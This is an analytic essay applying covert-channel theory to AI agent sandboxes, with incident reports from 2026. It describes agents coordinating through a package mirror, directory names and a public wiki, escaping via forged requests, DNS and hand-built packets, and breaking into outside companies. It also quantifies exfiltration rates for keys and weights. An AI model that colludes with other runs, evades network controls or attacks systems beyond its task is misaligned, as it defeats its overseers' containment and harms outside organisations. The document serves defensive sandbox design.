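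Fuzzy time used about 5 to 6% of the processor's capacity in Digital's tests. Gray noted that these tests measured total work, not how long users waited, although the kernel delayed every disk request and every reply. He and Gligor added that fuzzy time disrupts programs that legitimately need to coordinate with each other or control equipment in real time. Gray proposed an alternative in which a random bit switches the bus between a secure and an insecure mode every 10 milliseconds. Designers choose how often each mode occurs and can calculate the channel's resulting capacity, and they can close the channel by using only the secure mode.

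In an agent sandbox, fuzzy time could slow channels between two runs on the same host. It wouldn't slow a channel to an outside server, since the receiver has its own accurate clock. Fuzzy time would also spoil any test in which the agent must make a program run faster, because the agent could no longer time the program accurately.

### The NRL Pump

A pump controls a single connection, unlike fuzzy time, which affects every program on a machine. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a pump designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) for sending messages from a low system to a high one. The policy allows data to move in that direction, but the low system needs an acknowledgement to tell whether a message got lost. If the high system sends the acknowledgements, it can encode secrets in their timing.

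The Pump sits between the two systems. It stores each message in a buffer, acknowledges it to the low system, and separately delivers it to the high one. A Trojan horse on the high side can still let the buffer fill by accepting no messages. The Pump then can't acknowledge another message until the high system accepts one, so the Trojan horse again controls the timing of acknowledgments.

If a process can signal by delaying acknowledgements by either 1 or 2 units of time, it has Millen's channel, with a capacity of 0.69 bits per unit. Allowing longer delays as additional symbols raises the capacity towards 1 bit per unit. Kang and Moskowitz therefore give a worst-case bound of one bit per shortest possible acknowledgement time. For a connection that takes at least 10 milliseconds to acknowledge a message, the bound is 100 bits per second.

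That bound excludes the effect of the Pump's main defence, which is to add a random delay to each acknowledgement, based on a moving average of the high system's recent response times. The average delay still roughly matches the high system's speed, so the low system doesn't send messages faster than the high one can accept them. But a single acknowledgement reveals little about when the high system accepted a particular message. Kang and Moskowitz say that this lowers the capacity substantially and has almost no effect on performance when there is no Trojan horse. They based this on analysis in 1993 and had not yet built the Pump on a real multilevel system.

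A pump would suit packages that staff send into a sandbox. The sending server could confirm delivery, and the agent could influence only the timing of the confirmations. A pump would not work for a live mirror, because the agent sends each request to the outside and chooses its contents.

### Remedies proposed for agents

*AgenticOS* applies similar ideas to an agent's legitimate output, with remedies such as padding outputs and sending requests in fixed time windows. It aims to slow the channels that remain there until they are hard to exploit in practice, but gives no target rate. The paper presents a conceptual design and measures neither the channels nor the remedies.

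The effect of some remedies is easy to calculate. If an agent can choose any output length up to 64 kB, the length alone can carry 16 bits. Padding every output to a multiple of 4 kB leaves 16 possible sizes, which carry 4 bits. If the system sends at most one request at the end of each minute, whether it sends one carries one bit per minute.

An agent can still encode data in its choice of words when its summaries are padded and sent in fixed time windows. A summary of twenty sentences, each with two acceptable wordings, can carry 20 bits. The other two remedies, a template with fixed options and a limit on how many summaries the agent may send, reduce how much it can send this way.

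### Upper bounds for package requests

The same arithmetic applies to a package mirror. Suppose an agent can request any of 600,000 packages, and the mirror fetches each one from a public registry whose operator can read the names. Each request can then carry log₂ 600,000, or about 19.2 bits. At one request per second for eight hours, the agent can send about 69 kB in 28,800 requests, roughly the length of a long magazine article. This is an upper bound on what the names can carry, since it assumes a perfect code and no noise.

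If the mirror keeps copies, the registry receives each name only once, but this reduces the total by only about 130 bytes. Evaluators could reduce it further by fetching packages in hourly batches, in alphabetical order. The registry's records would then show which packages the agent requested each hour but not their order, and the total would fall to about 32 kB. The agent would have to wait up to an hour for each package.

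A complete bound must include every choice the agent has. If the mirror fetches packages immediately and the registry's operator can time the requests to the nearest millisecond, the agent can choose among 1,000 moments in each second. This adds about 10 bits per request and raises the eight-hour total to about 105 kB. Choosing among different versions of a package would add more.

### Keys and model weights

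Whether such rates matter depends on what the agent is trying to send. A typical encryption key has 256 bits, while the weights of a large model might take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An agent would first need access to the weights, which are normally outside the sandbox.

| Rate per run | 256-bit key | 1 TB of weights, one run | 1 TB of weights, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years | 250 years |
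| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 250,000 years | 25 years |
| 19.2 bits per second (one package name) | 14 seconds | 13,000 years | 16 months |
| 100 bits per second | 3 seconds | 2,500 years | 3 months |

Rate limits therefore protect weights well but do little to protect credentials. Even at the slowest rate in the table, where the criteria no longer called for logging, an agent can send a key in under an hour. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox or making them expire quickly is more useful. At one bit per second, a key that lasts one minute expires before the agent has sent a quarter of it.

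The last column shows how much protection is lost when many runs cooperate, each sending a different part of the weights for someone outside to put together. Gligor suggests adding up the rates of parallel channels for a rough estimate, but notes that the criteria neither required nor recommended considering channels in combination. With a limit of 100 bits per second per run, 10,000 runs could together send a terabyte in three months. A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights first. Evaluators who want to protect weights should therefore limit the total for all runs as well as the rate for each.

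In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outbound traffic from the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would have to send an unusual amount of data, which would give the company a chance to notice and block the transfer. Anthropic did not give a rate, but it expected to eventually set the limits low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult.

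### Short messages and single requests

Capacity describes a channel's long-run rate, so it can be misleading for short messages. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a noiseless channel whose first bit takes 1 unit of time, the second 2, the third 4, doubling each time. As the message grows, the average rate falls towards zero, so the capacity is zero. But the channel can deliver 4 bits without error in 15 units. Another of their channels, which sends 100 bits in the first unit and then only noise, also has zero capacity.

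The small message criterion was proposed for use alongside capacity. Designers specify the length of the message they are worried about, how quickly it would have to arrive, and how accurate it would have to be. For a sandbox, evaluators might require that no agent can send a 256-bit key with 99% accuracy during an eight-hour run. An average rate of just under 0.009 bits per second would be enough to break that rule.

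A channel with zero long-run capacity can still leak secrets. Suppose a package mirror is restricted to 1,000 approved packages and fetches each one from the registry the first time an agent requests it. After 1,000 fetches the channel is used up, so its long-run capacity is zero. But the agent can choose the order of the fetches, and 1,000 packages have enough possible orders to carry about 8,500 bits, which is enough for 33 256-bit keys. The evaluators can close the channel by fetching all the packages before the run starts.

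Limits on the number of requests can have a similar weakness. A name sent to a name server can have up to 253 characters. If an agent can fill 200 of them with any letters or digits, a single lookup carries over 1,000 bits, enough for four keys. A limit of one lookup per hour would not prevent that leak, even though it keeps the average to about 0.3 bits per second, well under the rate that the US criteria accepted.

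Rate limits are weaker still against harmful actions, because capacity depends only on how many different messages the receiver can distinguish. If an agent can only choose whether to visit one particular web address, its choice conveys at most one bit, but the visit might cancel an order or start a program that someone prepared in advance. To prevent this kind of harm, evaluators have to restrict where requests can go and what they can do there.

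## Incident reports: the package mirror at OpenAI

In 2026, agents at OpenAI used a package mirror to exchange messages between runs, and then to reach the internet. The company had believed its tests were well isolated. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* quotes the company's statement that agents could use the network only to install packages through an internal service, which acted as "a proxy and cache for package registries".

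The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known file to the mirror |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents get the mirror to relay a request to the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the mirror |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the mirror unavailable |
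| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt mirror into service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |

The report gives some inconsistent dates for the early events. Its narrative starts with a file from 8 May, but its timeline lists one from 20 April. The timeline also lists two "first" relayed requests, one on 26 May and one on 4 June, and describes both as reaching arbitrary destinations. These discrepancies don't change the order of events.

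### Notes left as files

The message board grew out of tasks that agents couldn't complete. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed documents from Google Drive but had no internet access. It tried to make the mirror fetch them and failed, but the attempt left a file on the mirror. On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it didn't have. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it, and uploaded a note that began "Agent seeks" and named the file. From the next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own.

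The shared attribute was the mirror's set of stored files. One agent changed it by uploading a file, and another read it by listing or downloading files, without needing to exploit any vulnerability. OpenAI had given many runs the same credential for the mirror, so an access rule based on that credential couldn't stop one run from accessing another's files.

The notes fit the standard definition of a storage channel, but Kemmerer would have called the channel overt because files are ordinary containers for data. Finding it didn't require subtle analysis. Normal access rules would have stopped the exchange if each run had used its own credential and private storage.

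The notes also met Kemmerer's requirement that the sender and receiver have some way to start the exchange. The agents had no prior agreement and didn't know who else was using the mirror, but one left a note where others were likely to search.

### Directory names after the repair

After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, restricted the kinds of request that agents could send to the mirror, and blocked the route they had used to become administrators. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the mirror also erased the messages, but only as a side effect. The repair left directory names open as another channel, because agents could still create directories without logging in and other agents could read the names.

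The most detailed account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a separate review by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. According to the review, one agent discovered on 8 July that it could create directories, and spent some hours probing whether this could help it cheat. About seven hours after the discovery, having concluded that its task was impossible, the agent created a directory whose name was a request for help. Within three hours of that message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

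Many of the messages were so short that an outsider could hardly follow them, yet other agents often understood them at once, without needing to agree on a code beforehand. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

Directory names were only one of several attributes that the agents used.

| Attribute of the mirror | How one run changed it | How another run read it |
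|---|---|---|
| Stored files | Uploaded a file | Listed or downloaded it |
| Properties, which are labels on stored items | Set a label | Looked up the labels |
| Names of cached pages | Requested a page with an invented name | Listed the cache |
| Directory names | Created a directory | Listed the directories |

A shared resource matrix has a separate row for each of these attributes, and removing the marks from one row leaves the others unchanged. OpenAI's repair dealt with the stored files. If an auditor had then rebuilt the matrix from an accurate description of the mirror, the row for directory names would still have shown an operation that modifies them and one that reads them.

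The names of cached pages are the hardest of these attributes to protect. The mirror stored the name of whatever an agent requested, so an agent could write to the mirror by trying to read something. A ban on uploads and new directories wouldn't have stopped this. Evaluators would have to hide the cache's contents from the agents, give each run a separate cache, or load a fixed set of packages before the run. Hiding the contents might still leave a timing channel.

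The directory channel was also fast. A directory name holds little text, so agents split files into many pieces and put each piece in a separate name. Wijk and colleagues counted about 973,000 pieces between 7 and 13 July. One piece they reproduce has about 180 characters of encoded data, or 1,080 bits. If the rest were similar, the board carried about 130 megabytes of files in five days. That is an average of roughly 2,400 bits per second, or 24 times the threshold for a high rate in the US criteria. The transfers were imperfect, and the reviewers could fully decode only 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified in the board's records.

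The board, unlike a timing channel, didn't need the sender and receiver to be active at the same time. One agent left notes for a successor with the same task. Some agents left scripts that posted messages after their own runs had ended, when the evaluators' scoring program opened a file. At least one of these messages revealed part of the command that started the scorer, and it reached agents that were still taking the test.

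Erasing the mirror also left the model unchanged. The research model behind most of the July activity had trained while the earlier message board and internet route existed. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. Training can act as a slow storage channel, since earlier runs change the model's weights and later runs start from them. An auditor who examines only the sandbox's services would miss this channel.

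### The route out through the mirror

OpenAI says the mirror had internet access only to download and install packages. On 26 May agents got around that limit with server-side request forgery, an attack in which a user induces a server to send a request of the user's choosing. The mirror sent the agents' request out of OpenAI's network. Agents later shared the technique on the message board, which gave others the same access.

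This is a transitive path in which agents were supposed to contact the mirror and the mirror was supposed to contact the outside. The forged requests broke the rule limiting what the mirror would fetch and from where. The mirror itself enforced that rule, so a flaw in the mirror was enough to defeat it.

OpenAI's direct network controls worked better. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. The controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the mirror instead. Other agents had already used the rebuilt mirror to open a public bug-tracking page for an open-source project. A firewall that limited the mirror to package registries would have blocked access to that page.

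Such a firewall would still have let agents exchange data, because outsiders can publish on many of the sites mirrors fetch packages from. In July, agents found a leaked credential for an account on an outside storage platform that OpenAI doesn't name. They published files there and had the mirror fetch some of them. The account also held credentials and other results. With a live mirror, agents can leave and collect data on any approved site that accepts uploads.

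Routes could also run through several outside services. On one route, an agent's request passed through a public web-testing service and a service that takes screenshots of websites, and the answer came back as an image that the agent decoded. A filter that searched replies for plain-text passwords would have missed this answer.

At least one other service besides the mirror forwarded requests. On 26 May, in unrelated runs where web access was permitted through WebCache, agents set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service and used it to reach other sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in.

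From 10 July the agents used the mirror route against Hugging Face, looking for information about how the benchmark's scorer worked or for solutions to their tasks. One agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Agents eventually ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 of the agents on the board took part, according to Wijk and colleagues.

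### Why channel analysis treats flaws separately

A classical analysis could have listed the message board but would probably have missed the forged requests, because it assumes that each operation in the trusted computing base follows its specification. A bug that lets a reader become an administrator, as happened on 26 June, creates an operation that nobody specified, so the matrix has no column for it. Looking for such bugs was a separate job for security testing and code verification.

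Gligor said the distinction between covert channels and implementation flaws was unresolved, because every covert channel is in some sense a flaw in how a system implements its policy. The guide therefore sorts channels by whether changing the system's specification could remove them, and by what drawbacks the change would have.

Channels through shared processors and memory appear under any specification. Others can be removed only by breaking something that users need. In Gligor's example, Unix refuses to delete a directory that contains anything, so a user at a low level who tries to delete one can learn whether a program at a higher level has put a file in it. Removing this channel would mean changing a rule that existing programs may depend on. The remaining channels can be removed without such disruption, and Gligor recommended eliminating them even in B1 systems, which didn't require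 covert channel analysis.

By this test, the names of cached pages belong with the Unix example, because a cache's main purpose is to store what users request. The directory names are harder to justify, since an agent can install a package without leaving named directories for strangers. But Wijk and colleagues report that in Artifactory the minimal permissions for installing packages also allowed creating directories. To close this channel, OpenAI would have had to filter out requests to create directories before they reached the mirror, or give each run its own mirror.

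The distinction also affects who can fix the problem. JFrog could fix the flaws in Artifactory, and ToolsLib (2026) reports that one July release included fixes for eight catalogued vulnerabilities that OpenAI had found. The message board wasn't a bug in the same sense, because Artifactory, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, isn't designed to isolate its users or prevent them from communicating. A fully patched copy shared by many runs could still carry messages.

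JFrog drew a different lesson in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), arguing that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. The company says that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repair helps, but it didn't contain these agents. OpenAI rebuilt the mirror within two days of the outage, and agents reached the internet through it again less than 47 hours later. This was only about three hours after the start of the earliest new runs in the transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied.

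The July release that fixed the earlier flaws was still vulnerable. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) lists it among the versions affected by a further vulnerability, which attackers were reportedly exploiting by September.

### Three causes of an incident

In an incident of this kind, an agent may misuse a permitted function, exploit a flaw in a trusted service, or benefit from a deployment that differs from its design. One incident can involve all three causes, but it helps to separate them because they call for different methods.

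| Cause | Example at OpenAI | Method that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a permitted function | Messages in the names of cached pages | A shared resource matrix based on an accurate description of the mirror |
| Flaw in a trusted service | Forged requests to the internet | Attack tests on the mirror, or in principle a proof about its code |
| Deployment that differs from its design | Possibly, a credential for reading that could also upload | Tests of what an agent can do in the running sandbox |

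The second pass of the matrix is a useful addition for flaws because it shows what a bug would expose. For example, it shows that an altered package could enter another run. Agents came close to using this route on 9 July, when they got the mirror to store their own container image (a ready-made copy of a software environment) under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used the image.

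The evidence for a faulty deployment is less clear. In its timeline, OpenAI calls the shared credential a "reader" credential, yet agents used it to write files. JFrog refers to "an upload credential left behind" that served as shared memory for the agents. If OpenAI meant the credential to be read-only, the deployed mirror differed from the design. A matrix built from that design would have omitted uploads, and only a test on the live system would have found the mistake. If OpenAI knew that runs could upload, the agents misused a permitted function when they left notes, and the matrix would have been enough to identify the channel.

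Anonymous access raises the same question. According to ToolsLib, JFrog's release notes say that some of the flaws could be combined into a critical attack when anonymous access is on, a setting that is off by default and not recommended for production. After the rebuild, agents created directories without logging in, so OpenAI's mirror evidently accepted at least some anonymous requests. Engineers may have allowed this deliberately so that runs could still install packages after losing the shared credential. If so, the deployment followed a faulty design.

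### Unsolved tasks and the pressure to search

Most agents never needed to look for a way out of the sandbox, and those that did were often stuck on their tasks. The July runs used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular vulnerability in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

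Some of this difference may come from time spent working rather than frustration. Agents rarely gave up, so those with unsolved tasks probably worked longer and had more opportunity to find the board. OpenAI found that the chance of taking part could rise with both task difficulty and the amount of reasoning. A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, although the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

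An auditor can't treat an obscure channel as safe under these conditions. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and some ran for days. Only one had to discover that directory names could carry messages, because the others could find the messages and copy the method.

None of this helped the agents on the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the target programs. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could simply have submitted these, but they believed from reading the benchmark's paper that it would check.

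Evaluators could reduce this pressure by removing impossible tasks and letting agents report that they are stuck. This would make a search less likely, but it wouldn't close any channel, and an agent might still explore for other reasons.

### The warnings in May and June

In late May, well before the outage, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the mirror as a message board and to reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* includes both episodes among the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on.

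After the outage in July, responders found clear signs that agents had become administrators of the mirror. OpenAI says the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication weren't apparent to the leaders responsible for the response. This may explain why the repair focused on credentials and the route to administrator rights. If the May team had added the board to a list of known channels for the sandbox, the people who rebuilt the mirror could have checked whether their changes closed that channel.

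On 27 June OpenAI's monitoring produced a useful alert and the responders interpreted it largely correctly, but nobody stopped the run. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and the June response suggests that an earlier alert might not have been enough to prevent the break-in.

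Most of this history comes from OpenAI. The company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, and JFrog has confirmed that Artifactory had previously unknown flaws. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, but OpenAI set the scope of their review and could remove non-public information from it. They didn't see the company's technical report before publication or check its claims. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for much of their analysis, and they warn that it made errors.

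Nearly all of the reviewers' data dates from 7 July or later, so the evidence for the directory names is much stronger than the evidence for the events between April and June. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents exchanged through the mirror from 7 July on. The reviewers' impression was consistent with this estimate, but they didn't investigate it carefully.

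They did see one transcript from before the rebuild, dated 26 June, in which an agent discovers that others are already posting messages for one another in properties. So agents had found a second way to leave messages more than a week before OpenAI took away the credential they had used for the first.

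## Incident reports: name lookups, read-only web access and miswired networks

In 2026, agents and attackers got out through name lookups, ordinary web requests and network connections that nobody had meant to leave open, as well as through package mirrors. The same three causes recur in these cases: misuse of a permitted function, a flaw in a trusted service, and a deployment that differs from its design. But one of the most serious incidents happened on a network that was working as the evaluators intended.

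### Name lookups in ChatGPT's code container

ChatGPT runs Python code for its users in a container. OpenAI described the container as unable to make direct outbound requests, and attempts to connect from it to outside hosts failed. But Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the container could still look up domain names, which left an outbound path open.

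A resolver has to forward an unfamiliar name to the domain's own server, because only that server has the records of which names exist under the domain. The resolver therefore can't check beforehand that the name is real. Some resolvers protect privacy by sending only part of the name to the other servers they query, but the domain's own server needs all of it. The answer comes back along the same path, and the domain's owner decides what is in it.

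A resolver that works correctly therefore delivers text the sender chose to a server the sender chose. A firewall around the container doesn't prevent this if the only traffic crossing it is a permitted query to an internal machine. Caching answers doesn't prevent it either, since the sender can use a new name each time. At one lookup per second, names with 200 freely chosen letters and digits can carry about 465 kB an hour, which is more text than most conversations contain.

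Check Point Research demonstrated the leak with a customised version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. The model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it didn't handle the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's approval. The researchers also sent commands in through the replies to the lookups, which gave them remote control of the container.

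The sender here was a person who had hidden instructions in a prompt, so the case is closer to the military's Trojan horse than to an agent searching for an exit. An agent under test could use the same path, though, and receive instructions or solutions in the replies. The cause was misuse of a permitted function. OpenAI's description of the container was accurate in a narrow sense, because the resolver made the outbound requests. A shared resource matrix with a row for queried names would have shown the problem.

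Check Point Research reported the flaw to OpenAI, which replied that it had already found the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and the researchers published their account on 30 March.

### The training run of 20 September

In September, seven months after that fix, OpenAI had another security failure involving name lookups. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent training on search tasks was supposed to see only a stored, offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of name lookups, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. The lookup filter was part of the boundary that the agent got through, whereas in the ChatGPT container the names themselves had carried the data.

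Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI had recently upgraded its security, after the attack on Hugging Face, but that the upgrades proved insufficient. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

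OpenAI had a safety case for the training run, meaning a written argument, backed by evidence, that the run was safe enough. According to the company's own account, quoted by IANS, the safety case assumed that the model had no route to the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that got through. The first assumption was false, and although the second held, monitoring was of limited use without a working way to stop the run. The response took ten times as long as the detection, and a live connection can transmit a stolen password in well under a second.

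OpenAI called the problem a gap in its controls over network restrictions, which could mean a bug in the filter or a wrong setting. Either way, the running system differed from the design, which allowed no live access. A test from inside the container could therefore have found a gap that a matrix based on the design would miss. A sandbox that uses a stored copy of the web shouldn't need outside name lookups. Its resolver could answer every query with the address of the server that holds the copy, and forward nothing.

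OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the fix and attacked its own system to look for further gaps.

### A way around a broken proxy

A proxy can control only the traffic that passes through it. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reported in November on an internal OpenAI research model whose sandbox proxy had failed. The model built its own network packets, which programs normally leave to the operating system, and probed Amazon cloud services to try to reach the internet.

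A rented cloud machine often has connections besides the route the customer set up. It may be able to reach the provider's services for name lookups, storage or machine settings, and that traffic may bypass the customer's proxy. An engineer who thinks the proxy is the only exit can easily leave these services out of the design, and an auditor who works from that design will leave them out of the matrix.

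If network rules outside the container block everything except the proxy, a broken proxy leaves the agent with no connection. If the rules also leave the provider's services reachable, the agent has a second connection that the designers either overlooked or set up wrongly. An evaluator can find out which is true by switching off the proxy and trying to connect.

The model started searching after a malfunction, whereas the agents that searched on OpenAI's mirror were mostly stuck on very hard tasks. An ordinary sandbox fault can evidently give an agent the same reason to search, even when the task is easy.

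### The German wiki and read-only access

In May and June, OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of messages to one another on DSEWiki, a mostly dormant German wiki about programming, while doing timed research tasks on the live web. OpenAI intended to let them read websites but not write to them, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

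The restriction seems to have been based on the type of web request. By convention, a GET request asks for a page, while a POST request submits something, such as a comment or an order. But a proxy that passes only GET requests doesn't prevent writing. The address in a GET request can contain text, such as search terms, and the server passes that text to a program that can do anything with it, including save it.

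DSEWiki appears to have run UseModWiki, which reached version 1.0 in 2003. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, traces the problem to a software module that mixes text from the web address with text from submitted forms. The wiki couldn't distinguish the two, so it accepted edits sent in a GET request. Some later web tools had the same weakness, including Django, whose developers removed the feature in stages between 2008 and 2015.

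Old wikis are an extreme case, but even a well-written site usually logs the addresses that visitors request, so a GET request changes at least the log. Many sites also let people confirm an email address or leave a mailing list by opening a link. Bell and LaPadula's rules let a program read a file at a lower security level, and on a single computer it can do so without revealing that it has done so. Over a network, the program must first send a request, which is itself a write to the lower level.

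Willison gives a timeline based on the investigation by four outside researchers. Agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting links on DSEWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and cleaned it up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, many of them answers that others could use before their time ran out. On 19 June they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they started making backup copies whose names began with ZZZ. The editing stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

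The agents used the wiki for more than answers. SiliconANGLE reports that some tried to predict future questions by working out the random numbers behind them, and that a set of "heartbeat" pages helped agents tell when their sessions were about to end. They also shared a way to make the proxy treat a blocked site as a permitted one. That would be a flaw in a trusted service and a second cause of the incident, but the agents needed only the permitted function to leave messages on the wiki.

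People noticed the activity at different times. The moderator saw it within nine days of the first post. Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses, who browsed like a person would, first appeared on 21 June, according to SiliconANGLE. The editing stopped the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, writes that the edits went undetected until late August, but that date fits only the outside researchers' discovery.

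The researchers identified about 17,000 suspected agent edits on DSEWiki. According to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, they had only the posts as evidence and acknowledged that they didn't know everything about the agents' actions. They guessed, partly from account names such as "OpenAIResearcher", that the agents were OpenAI's, which OpenAI later confirmed.

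It is still unclear how so many agents chose the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents where to look. This would be the same slow channel through a model's weights that may have operated at OpenAI's mirror. But some of the knowledge was easy to find. When the researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of software a GET request can write to, its list included early wikis. When they asked for examples, UseModWiki was the second wiki it named. An auditor could have asked the same questions before the agents started.

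A matrix that covers only the sandbox's own services would have missed this channel, because the shared attribute was a page on an external server. The cautious way to include the outside web is to give it a single row and assume that every request can read and modify it. Under that assumption, all runs with live web access have a channel to one another, even if the proxy blocks POST requests. Evaluators who need isolated runs have to give up the live web or restrict it to sites whose behaviour they have checked.

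### Evaluations with an open connection

In the incidents at Anthropic, the network was open, so the models did not need a clever way out. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of outside organizations. Four of the six runs had attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

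All six runs used environments from Irregular, a company that builds security tests. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a secret string. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were online without either company knowing.

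Models reached real systems outside the sandbox. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the registry that Python programmers use. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after it concluded that the company was real.

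The cause is a deployment that differed from its design, and this is the clearest example of that among the 2026 incidents. No agent had to exploit a flaw in the sandbox or misuse a permitted service to get out. A formal proof about the intended network would have been correct but would not have helped, because the deployed network was different. Attempting one connection from inside each environment before the run would probably have revealed the mistake. Anthropic lists checking all internet access paths first among the measures that could have helped.

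OpenAI's models had the same problem in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that a model had exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name, and had used credentials it found to operate the site. AI companies that buy evaluations from the same supplier can all send their models into the same faulty sandbox, even if each company audits its own sandbox well.

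In a September follow-up, Anthropic explained that its first count was incomplete because its search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

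The follow-up also revised Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had said its models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. By September it thought the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that it was not a simulation, the model mostly kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A sentence in a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a network control. In these runs it may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

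### Internet access that the evaluators intended

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, but it had intentionally given its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations.

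In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The messages connected runs that were supposed to be separate, much as the German wiki had.

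None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. Of the three causes, only misuse of a permitted function fits. Covert channel analysis helps little here because it looks for communication that the policy forbids, and the network policy allowed everything. The task prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they had to leave alone, but according to OpenAI, it didn't say how they could use the open internet. The evaluators had limits on that use in mind, but those limits were in neither the prompt nor the firewall rules.

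The institute's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. General monitoring of the institute's systems had flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Without those restrictions, its traffic would have looked much more like the downloads the evaluators expected. The institute has since said it will restrict internet access and watch evaluations as they run.

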